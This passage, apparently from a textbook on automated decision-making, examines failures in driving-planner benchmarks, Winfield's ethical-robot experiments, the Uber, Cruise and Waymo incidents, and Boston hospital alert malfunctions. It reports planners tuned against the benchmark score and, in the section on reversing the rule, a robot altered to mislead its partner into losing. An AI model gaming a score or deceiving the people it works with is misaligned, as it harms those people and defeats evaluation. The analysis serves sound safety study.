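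The simulated traffic is also unrealistic. Replayed vehicles do not respond to the planner's car and can drive into it, while reactive ones keep strictly to the centre of their lane and are too passive. A recording of the original human driver scores 94 on Val14 with replayed traffic but only 80 with reactive traffic, well below PDM-Closed. The recording cannot respond when the other cars do something new, so its lower score doesn't show that PDM-Closed drives better than people. Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 collisions that Mosaic caused and attributed 12 to faults in the benchmark, such as runs that began just before an unavoidable crash.

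A planner can also get a high score because it was optimized for the test. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) describes tuning planners directly against nuPlan's official score, using separate training scenarios. In *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), further training by trial and error raised a learned planner's nuPlan score but also increased its peak jerk, the sharpest change in acceleration, which passengers feel as a jolt.

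Failures with the same score can also differ in how much harm they do. On interPlan, a car that waits behind a parked van until the run ends scores zero, and so does a car that hits an oncoming vehicle while trying to pass.

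## A robot told to prevent harm to two people at once

A driving planner such as PDM-Closed simulates several possible paths and picks the one with the best score. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small robot that used much the same method to protect others from harm. The robot rescued a single "person", played by another robot, on every run. When two were in danger at once, it often rescued neither, although it had time to reach one of them.

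### Asimov's first law as a rule

The robot's rule resembles the first of the three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. That law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. The second law requires a robot to obey orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two. Researchers who use the laws as a test case don't necessarily endorse them; *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) mentions their "obvious shortcomings".

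One shortcoming is that the two halves of the first law can conflict. If a person is about to walk into a hole, and the robot can stop them only by bumping into them, it must either risk injuring the person or let them fall. Winfield and colleagues dealt with this by scoring danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Their worked example gives the robot four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
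|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot and human collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

The rule for choosing, slightly reworded, is:

```
if    the human is equally safe whatever the robot does
then  choose an action that is safe for the robot
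else  choose an action that is least unsafe for the human
```

The human's score differs between rows, so the last line applies and the robot moves ahead and to the right. It accepts a collision, which it would normally avoid, because every other action leaves the human in the hole.

### The consequence engine

The team called the program that produces these predictions a consequence engine. Every half a second it goes through four steps:

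1. It lists the possible actions. The team laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over the area around the hole and the robot's destination, and moving to any one of those points counts as an action.
2. It simulates each action for the next 10 seconds, including the movements of everyone else. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second was enough for 300 simulated seconds, or 30 actions.
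3. It scores the predicted danger to the robot and to the others.
4. It passes the scores to the robot's controller, which picks the best action.

The physical robot used a more graduated version of the rule. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes how the robot scored each action with a weighted sum, which included how close the action brought the robot to its destination, whether it endangered the robot and whether it left anyone else in danger. When the simulation predicted that somebody would fall, an extra term favoured moving towards them.

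The engine can represent much that MYCIN could not, including time, movement and harm. It needs no frame axioms, because the simulator calculates where everything will be after each action.

### One person, then two

The robots were e-pucks, small wheeled machines, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The robot with the engine, called A after Asimov, received the hole's position and all the robots' movements from an overhead tracking system. The robot playing the human, H, drove straight ahead and steered away from obstacles, but could not detect the hole. To save H, A had to get in H's way so that H's obstacle avoidance would turn it aside.

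With one H heading for the hole, A left its route, deflected H and then continued to its destination, on every run. The team then added a second, H2, and started both at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014) gives the results of the 33 runs:

| Number saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

In videos of the failed runs, A starts towards one H, turns towards the other almost immediately, and loses so much time that it reaches neither. Winfield calls this dithering. The successes depended on chance, because no two runs began in exactly the same way and the engine sometimes detected danger to one H early enough for A to deflect that H before the other affected the calculation.

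The scoring explains why the rule gave A so little guidance. Dennis and colleagues later wrote the rule so that it adds up the danger to all the people involved. If D(a) is that total for action a, the rule keeps the actions

{ a : D(a) ≤ D(a′) for every possible action a′ }

If a collision counts as 4 and a fall as 10, heading for H gives 4 + 10 = 14, heading for H2 gives 10 + 4 = 14, and standing still gives 20. The rule excludes standing still and leaves the other two actions tied. A small change, such as a few millimetres' difference in position, can break the tie one way and then the other way half a second later, because the engine keeps no record of its previous calculation.

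This was an adaptability failure. The engine correctly detected that both H and H2 were in danger, but the rule had no way to settle on one of them. The engine also failed to anticipate what A would do. Each simulation follows a single action for 10 seconds and assumes that A will carry it through, so the engine could predict that heading for H would save H, but not that A would turn back half a second later.

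The team arranged the starting positions to make the choice as even as possible, so the 42% does not estimate how often such a robot would fail elsewhere. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a repeat of the e-puck experiment with NAO robots, which are humanoid and about 60 centimetres tall. The rescuer dithered there too. In three of five trials the robot, which Winfield called "pathologically indecisive", set off towards one robot and then switched to the other.

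### A rule for sticking to a choice

The team could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they wanted to test an evenly balanced dilemma, and they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide whom a robot saves.

That is a good reason for not ranking the two people, but it does not justify letting A abandon a rescue halfway. Hardly any ethical theory holds that two deaths are better than one, and a robot can pick one person at random and then continue with that rescue. A commenter on Winfield's post quoted a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots do this when two harms are equal.

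Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, considered the simplest such rule, which is to remember the first decision and stick to it. They rejected it as "just as bad", a change from indecision to "uni-decision", but gave no counts. The 2014 results suggest that the rule would have done better than dithering in this dilemma. Over 33 runs the dithering robot saved 22 of the 66 robots in danger. If it had always had time to reach its first choice, as Winfield thought it did on the failed runs, sticking to that choice would have saved at least 33.

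The rule would do worse where circumstances change, because a robot that never reconsiders will keep chasing somebody who has already turned away from the hole. Frequent recalculation also made the single rescues reliable. The engine calculates H's path as a straight line, which real robots follow only roughly, and each new calculation corrects the error. A better rule would update the predictions every half second but change the target only when the first person was safe or out of reach.

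Whichever rule they chose, the designers would be adapting, rather than the robot. They watched the videos, worked out the cause and could rewrite the program, as Airbus revised its spoiler logic after Warsaw. Robot A had no memory of earlier runs, so it would have kept dithering however often it failed. To adapt itself, it would have to record its failed rescues and become less likely to switch as a result.

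A later version did change its behaviour during a trial. If it called out "danger!" and the robot playing the human replied that it understood, the engine reclassified that robot from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it continue. The designers had written this option in advance too. A reply is also weak evidence that somebody will take care. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, argues that a robot must do more than choose correctly in a well-defined moral problem, because people may deceive it about which problem it faces.

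### What a formal check left out

Dennis and colleagues tried to prove that a consequence engine makes the right choices. They rebuilt it for a simulated 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle and analysed it with a model checker, a program that goes through every possible course of events. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

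The researchers could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the person who needed help. They did prove that a human never falls in if the robot registers that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

It is odd that this holds for both humans, since a robot that could reach either of two people in danger would have to leave one at risk. Dennis and colleagues explain that the robot never faced that choice. Its first move always took it to the same far corner, and whenever both humans were in danger after that, the hole blocked its way to the second human. The proof is correct, but the grid did not contain the dilemma in which the physical robot had failed.

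In their version, the designers also set an order of priority that puts humans before robots. This order treats all humans as one group, so the robot cannot use it to choose between two people. The designers could have listed each person separately, but they would then have had to decide who came first.

### Dangers outside the simulator

A consequence engine can predict only what its simulator models. A's simulator had a fixed, pre-programmed model of the arena, so if somebody had opened a second hole during a run, the engine would have given a path straight into it a score of 0, which is defined as safe. But the engine assigns 0 whenever the simulation predicts no harm, even if the simulator is missing a hazard. This is the same closed-world assumption, applied to a physics simulator instead of a list of facts.

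The engine also models other people very simply, as objects that keep their speed and direction unless something is in the way. In another of Winfield's experiments, two robots with consequence engines approached each other head-on. They passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the fifth, each turned into the other's path because its engine had predicted that the other robot would go straight, and they sidestepped back and forth before getting past. People are harder to predict than these robots, and a person whom a robot tries to block may step round it.

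Every collision scores 4, whoever the person is. A low-speed bump might only startle a healthy adult, but it could break a frail person's hip. The engine also checks only the next 10 seconds, so it would not count a harm that took 11 seconds to arrive.

The engine also cannot choose an action that is missing from its list. A could move or stop but could not shout a warning, which might have saved the two in danger if they had been human. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes a road crash that involved the same limit. A lorry slowly backed towards a driverless shuttle, which had no rule for the situation and could not reverse.

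Once designers have thought of a second hole, a frail person or a warning, they can add it to the simulator. A simulator is easier to extend than a list of rules because one new object affects the predictions for every action.

### Reversing the rule

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed how much a robot's behavior depends on the part of its program that scores outcomes. Two NAO robots played a two-button guessing game. One played a human who did not know which button was correct. The other had the answer and pointed to the correct button when its partner headed for the wrong one.

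The researchers then changed only the one line that determined whose success counted and whether it counted for or against an action. One change made the helper ignore its partner and take the reward itself. Another made it mislead its partner into losing, although it gained nothing by doing so. The code that predicted the partner's behaviour was the same in all three versions.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build, and that preventing misuse requires governance backed by legislation because engineering cannot do it. The ethical rule itself may not add to the danger, since someone who wanted a harmful robot would need it to predict people's behaviour and could develop that ability without any interest in ethics. The experiment is more useful for understanding accidents than misuse. A mistake in that one line could make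 the robot use its knowledge of a person against them, and testing how accurately it predicts behaviour would not detect the mistake.

These remain laboratory demonstrations. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) said that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use and that none seemed likely for some years.

### Tests for recognizing new risks

None of these experiments tested whether a robot could recognize a danger its designers had left out. In *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds*, Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin (2023) propose ways to test this. They define anticipatory thinking as the ability to identify risks and reduce them in advance, as people do when they take an umbrella or insure a car. They compare current AI systems to insurers who deal only in known risks with plenty of past data, such as fire and flood. The paper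 sets out challenges for other researchers but does not report how any system performed on them.

Two of the challenges use *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup*, a video game with 100 levels and more than 600 kinds of monster. The game generates new levels each time, and a character who dies stays dead. The first challenge is about long-term strategy, such as finding protection against poison before entering a region full of spiders. The second is about immediate tactics, where the player should guard against the worst outcomes even when it cannot tell which one will happen. A's engine could not do this because it scores only one predicted future for each action.

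The monsters are new to a beginner, but the game's source code is public, so a programmer could look up every monster and write rules for it, as programmers could for interPlan's eight types of scene. The game tests anticipation only if the people who build the AI player cannot do this.

The other two challenges concern perception in self-driving cars, which have encountered hazards their designers had not considered. In one, researchers collect objects that a car has misidentified on the road, such as faded stop signs, and use a generative model to produce similar examples for testing. In the other, the model puts familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements. In one real incident, a car encountered a truck carrying traffic lights. A vision system can identify the truck and the lights correctly, but the car must also recognise that the lights do not control traffic, or it may stop on a motorway.

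A generator can produce far more scenes than a person could write, and changing the scenes for each test would prevent programmers from fitting rules to a published list. But the first challenge depends on a car having already made the mistake, and the second only rearranges objects the generator already has.

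## Self-driving car collisions in Tempe and San Francisco

A self-driving car usually relies on perception software, much of it trained on examples, to turn sensor readings into symbols such as "bicycle", and on written rules to determine how it responds to them. In 2018, a car of this kind hit a woman walking in Tempe, Arizona, and she died. In 2023, another hit a woman walking in San Francisco, who suffered serious injuries. Investigators published a timeline of each collision in fractions of a second, so readers can separate the software's mistakes about the scene from what the rules then made the car do.

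### Labels as predictions

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division was testing drove along a main road in Tempe at about 44 mph (70 km/h). The car struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, well away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software had calculated.

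The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, and from a goal that depended on the label. As the NTSB describes them, the rules were roughly:

```
goal(X) = follow_lane   if  label(X) = vehicle and in_lane(X)
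goal(X) = follow_lane   if  label(X) = bicycle and in_lane(X)
goal(X) = none          if  label(X) = other
goal(X) = none          if  label(X) = pedestrian and not near_crosswalk(X)
history(X) = empty      if  label(X) has just changed
```

The software treated an object labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from her measured speed that she would cross, as long as it kept labelling her as a pedestrian.

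Using labels to predict movement is sensible because most cars and bicycles in a lane continue along it. Even the last rule makes sense if a new label means a different object has appeared, but it does harm when the same object gets a new label.

### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
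| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
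| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman in good time. Judging by the NTSB's road measurements, she walked about nine metres in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, at a brisk 1.6 metres per second. A program that joined up her successive positions could have predicted that she would reach the car's lane. But each time the system changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions. Whenever a label lasted long enough for a new history to begin, the system assigned her a goal along the road instead of across it.

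The perception error was that the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. "Bicycle" was partly right, since she was pushing one, and none of the four labels fitted a person on foot with a bicycle very well. The prediction rule, however, treated anything labelled "bicycle" as somebody riding along the lane. This misinterpretation is like that of the library's overdue atlas, except that here the rules kept discarding sensor evidence that contradicted it.

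The NTSB's report is not quite consistent about the software's missing provision for jaywalkers, people who cross away from a crosswalk. In one passage, the NTSB says the software failed to label her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. In a later passage, it says the software could identify pedestrians anywhere but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. The later explanation fits better with the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which describes how the software handled pedestrians away from crosswalks once it had labelled them. If that is right, the missing goal would not necessarily have caused a collision by itself, but it left the car dependent on the software labelling her consistently, which the software did not do.

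Uber's prediction rules left out jaywalking, even though the company had foreseen it and prepared its operators for it. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the test operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Their training included dummies that simulated pedestrians.

### One second without braking

The software had a separate set of rules for emergencies. It defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a jerk (a change in braking force) of more than 5 metres per second cubed. On detecting one, it held back the brakes for a second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The second gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, although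 no alarm told the operator that it had begun. If the danger remained, two further rules applied:

```
brake up to the limit                 if  that would avoid the collision
sound an alarm and slow gradually     otherwise
```

The car would therefore brake hard to prevent a collision, but not to make an unavoidable one less severe. In Tempe, the delay left only 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

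The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if it had braked immediately, within its limit on jerk, instead of delaying. With the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted afterwards, the speed would have been in the low 20s, which is much less dangerous. To avoid her altogether, the car would almost certainly have had to start braking earlier, during the four seconds when every path the software predicted for her stayed out of the car's lane.

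### The operator and the company

Uber designed the system on the assumption that the person in the driver's seat would be watching the road. On this trip the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, and named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash.

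The NTSB also found that the pedestrian had contributed to the collision by crossing in front of the approaching car, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement, and that Arizona had contributed by supervising the testing poorly. It mainly criticised Uber's safety culture. People are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, yet about five months before the collision Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the cameras pointing at the operators.

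Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a favorable result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing body, ran the same model of car at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

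Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two operators and a top speed of 25 mph. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked even when that would only reduce the force of an impact. Volvo's system also stayed on.

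In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. However, it also correctly labelled her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before that moment, so the simulation does not show whether the new prediction rules would have worked with the old, unstable labels.

### A frontal collision recorded as a side impact

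The relevant rules in the San Francisco case were those for what to do after a collision. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing Fifth Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove forward with her underneath.

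Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with confidential parts of Exponent's blacked out. Exponent gives this sequence:

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the woman; taxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
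| −0.25 | Taxi starts to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | Taxi moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Software detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | Taxi stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

Cruise's software predicted other road users' movements with a learned model. Before the Nissan hit the woman, their predicted paths were already consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either path would conflict with the taxi's own. It did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her, or for where she might land. Exponent counted this anticipation failure as a contributing factor.

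It is less clear whether anticipating the first collision would have prevented the second. Exponent concluded that the taxi might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The conclusion about the taxi is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided her completely. A taxi that reacted to the Nissan's impact would have had two seconds to spare. The taxi's behaviour after it hit her compares much less favourably with a human driver's. Exponent wrote that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without investigating.

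After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how serious it was and chose a way of stopping. Exponent's full list of responses is among the redacted parts, but the choice in this case amounted to:

```
emergency_stop         if  hit(person) and impact(front)
outermost_lane_stop    if  hit(person) and impact(side)
```

The software used the object's tracked position just before contact to work out which side of the taxi had been hit. By then the woman was lying so close to the taxi that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software located her beside the taxi, recorded a side impact and selected the less urgent response, pulling over.

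As in Tempe, the software had stopped labelling her consistently as a pedestrian, but this time the label did not affect the car's response, because Cruise's rules treated everything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person. That is a sound precaution against unreliable labels, but the rules still relied on the software's estimate of her position, which was wrong.

A second error, in the taxi's digital map, also contributed to the movement. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have had to move to stop there. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software calculated that the taxi had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. If the software had identified the point of impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was.

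Once the taxi was moving, resistance from the woman's body triggered its traction control. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but neither labelled nor tracked them. It finally stopped the taxi because the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which it treated as a vehicle fault. The published analysis mentions no check for a person under the car.

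### How "minimal risk" came to mean leaving the lane

A "minimal risk condition" is the state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue normally. A 2018 Arizona order, quoted by the NTSB, defines it as a "reasonably safe state", such as a complete stop. By that definition, the taxi had reached a minimal risk condition 1.78 seconds after the impact.

But a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another collision or block an ambulance. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reports that people complained about stranded Cruise taxis almost from the start of the service in 2022, and said they interfered with emergency vehicles. These complaints show why an operator would want its cars out of the way, whether or not they influenced Cruise's rules. According to Exponent, Cruise's manoeuvre is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, away from active traffic if possible.

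Cruise also had a five-level scale for faults in the car itself, and the three most serious levels had different fallback rules:

| Level | What has failed | Fallback rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A malfunction puts the car's ability to drive at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while steering away from high-risk areas such as junctions |
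| 5 | The whole of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The scale ranks how well the car can still move, on the assumption that a car should move to the side of the road if it can do so safely. That is reasonable after a sensor fault, when nobody is touching the car, but after a collision, moving may be the most dangerous thing the car can do. The software tested for "minimal risk" by checking the car's position on a map, so the test could not detect the risk to somebody under the car.

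### Cruise's response to the crash

The human causes of the first impact are clear. The Nissan's driver failed to give way and then fled, and the woman had walked into the road against the signal. The reports explain much less about the organizational causes of the dragging. Exponent did not examine Cruise's safety culture, Quinn Emanuel left out the safety of its cars, and neither report explains how Cruise had tested its pull-over rule or why nobody had corrected the map.

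Quinn Emanuel documents how Cruise behaved afterwards. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the taxi had dragged the woman. Executives who briefed regulators that day did not mention the dragging and relied on a video to show it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Cruise was preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed its car for the first collision, and it continued to give journalists an incomplete account. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

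Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them. It interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but none of the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. According to Koopman (2024), a safety analysis based on the two reports, Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24%.

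These failings could have delayed a repair to the software, although they did not injure the woman. Every other Cruise taxi with the same software had the same rule for side impacts, and regulators could not act on a danger they did not know about. In November 2023, Cruise recalled its driverless cars to change the software so that the cars would stay still after a similar collision.

### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

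Two years later, stopped robotaxis blocked traffic in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped mid-journey. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

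Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns to cross. Sometimes a car first requests a "confirmation check" from a human, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a surge of requests and a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

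A small shortage of staff is enough to cause this. If λ requests arrive each minute and staff can answer only μ, the backlog after t minutes is

(λ − μ)t

Suppose, for illustration, that cars send 12 requests each minute and staff can answer 10. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait six minutes for an answer. Meanwhile, it may block the junction and delay everyone behind it.

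The cars had identified the dark signals correctly, and the rule covered each of them. It failed because it depended on staff having time to answer, which is reasonable to expect when one signal breaks down but not when hundreds do at once. In Tempe, Uber had relied on one person to supervise one car, and she was not paying attention, whereas Waymo's staff could have fallen behind even if they had all been attentive.

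The four-way stop rule also works poorly in gridlock, because drivers cannot take turns when the junction is full. At some junctions police officers were directing traffic by hand, and drivers there should follow the officer.

Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. This is plausible, since human drivers faced the same junctions, but it is the company's own assessment. The figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show whether Waymo is right, because it counts successful crossings without measuring how long cars blocked traffic.

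Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park during the outage, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Pulling over was the right response in this case, although a self-driving car had dragged a woman along Fifth Street while pulling over. Waymo then announced a software update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts. If the update lets them cross dark junctions with fewer confirmation checks, it should shorten the queue, but staff will also have fewer chances to correct a car that misjudges a junction.

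## Hospital alerts that misread their own codes

The cars in Tempe and San Francisco misjudged what their sensors had detected. A hospital alert instead depends on codes that people and other programs have stored in a patient's electronic record, and it can fail if the codes change. At a hospital in Boston, a reminder about thyroid tests stopped appearing for new patients because a drug's code number had changed. Nobody corrected the error for more than three years.

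### Trigger, condition and value set

Hospitals call these alerts clinical decision support. Each alert has a trigger, an event such as a doctor ordering a drug or opening a patient's chart, that makes the program run a rule. If the rule's condition holds, the alert "fires", meaning that a message appears. An alert takes its facts from the patient's record, whereas MYCIN prompted a physician to enter them.

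To test a condition such as "takes cyclosporine", the program needs a value set, a list of the codes that count as cyclosporine. RxNorm, a standard American drug vocabulary, has separate codes for the capsule (835923), the oral solution (371667) and the eye drops (351291). The value set determines which patients the program treats as taking the drug.

The Boston alert concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can make the thyroid gland underactive or overactive. Guðjónsson, Jóhannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Amiodarone induced thyroid dysfunction*, followed all 262 people in Iceland who started the drug in 2014 with a normal thyroid, and 22.5% of them developed a thyroid disorder. Brigham and Women's Hospital wanted its patients on amiodarone to have a blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) every year. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical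 decision support system malfunctions*, describe the reminder, which in simplified form was:

```
remind_tsh(P)      if  on_amiodarone(P) for at least 1 year
                       and not tsh_result(P) in the past year

on_amiodarone(P)   if  medication_list(P) contains a code in {40}
```

Suppose Carol has taken amiodarone since March 2008 and last had a TSH test in April 2009. In June 2010 her doctor opens her chart, which triggers the rule. The program finds code 40 on her medication list with a start date more than two years ago, and it finds no TSH result from the past year, so both conditions hold and the reminder appears.

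### How code 40 became 7099

In November 2009, the hospital's record system changed its internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099. The rule still listed only 40. Patients who were already taking the drug kept the old code, so the change affected only people who started later. David, in this example, started in March 2010 and has never had a TSH test:

| Patient | Code in record | Chart opened | Reminder due | Reminder shown |
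|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 40 | June 2010 | Yes | Yes |
| David | 7099 | June 2010 | No, because he started three months ago | No |
| David | 7099 | June 2011 | Yes | No |

The fault had no effect for the first year because no patient with the new code was due for a reminder yet. The number of reminders then fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking amiodarone and patients with the new code replaced them. For example, if 40% of patients stopped each year, the alert would still give all the reminders due after one year, 60% after two years and 36% after three.

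In February 2013 one of the researchers, Adam Wright, was demonstrating the record system and happened to choose this alert as his example. It failed to fire for several test patients. The hospital corrected the rule the next day.

To estimate how many reminders had gone missing, the team fitted a line to the alert's daily counts from before and after the fault:

expected firings on day t = b₀ + b₁t + b₂w

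Here w is 1 at weekends, when fewer alerts fire, and 0 on weekdays, while b₁ accounts for the usual growth in alerts over time. The model predicted 33,293 reminders during the fault, but the alert fired 23,519 times, so 9,774 (29%) were missing. The illustration above would give a shortfall of about 28%.

This is an estimate of missing reminders, not missed tests. One patient can account for several reminders, and some doctors would have ordered the test anyway. But doctors do forget to order tests. *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* found that 17.3% of 1,306 patients who had started long-term amiodarone had no thyroid test over 18 months.

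The rule was correct when it was written. Until November 2009, code 40 on a patient's medication list meant that the patient was taking amiodarone. Then the drug's code changed, and code 40 identified only patients who had started amiodarone before the change. The program kept applying the old test correctly. This is therefore a misinterpretation, like the library's overdue atlas, except that the library's fault was there from the start. Someone reading the thyroid rule carefully in 2012 would have found nothing wrong with it, because the change was in a separate drug dictionary.

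### Three more malfunctions in Boston

After the amiodarone discovery, the team drew graphs of how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired, and investigated three more malfunctions:

| Alert | What went wrong | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | 39 months | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added two conditions, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
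| All reminders | A software upgrade had a side effect | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Antiplatelet drug for patients with heart disease | A drug classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. The two conditions in the lead alert concerned the child's sex and whether the child smoked. Neither specified which answer to accept, and the system treated an unspecified answer as false. Somebody later removed both conditions, which ended the fault before the researchers knew about it. The hospital's log of rule changes had no entry for this alert since 2006, and a second, automatic log had a bug, so Wright and colleagues had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

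The software upgrade made reminders fire for the wrong patients. A two-month-old boy's record, for example, showed reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol screening. This was an ordinary programming error, and the problem with the lead alert was an editing error, so neither involved misinterpretation.

One antiplatelet alert recommended a drug such as aspirin, which makes blood less likely to clot, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. It relied on a separate classification service to identify these drugs. After a server restart, the service began returning an empty list for the antiplatelet classes. The alert then fired for all patients with coronary artery disease, including those on aspirin, because none of their drugs counted as antiplatelet. This is another example of the closed-world assumption, since the program could not distinguish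 a list that was correctly empty from one that was empty because of a fault.

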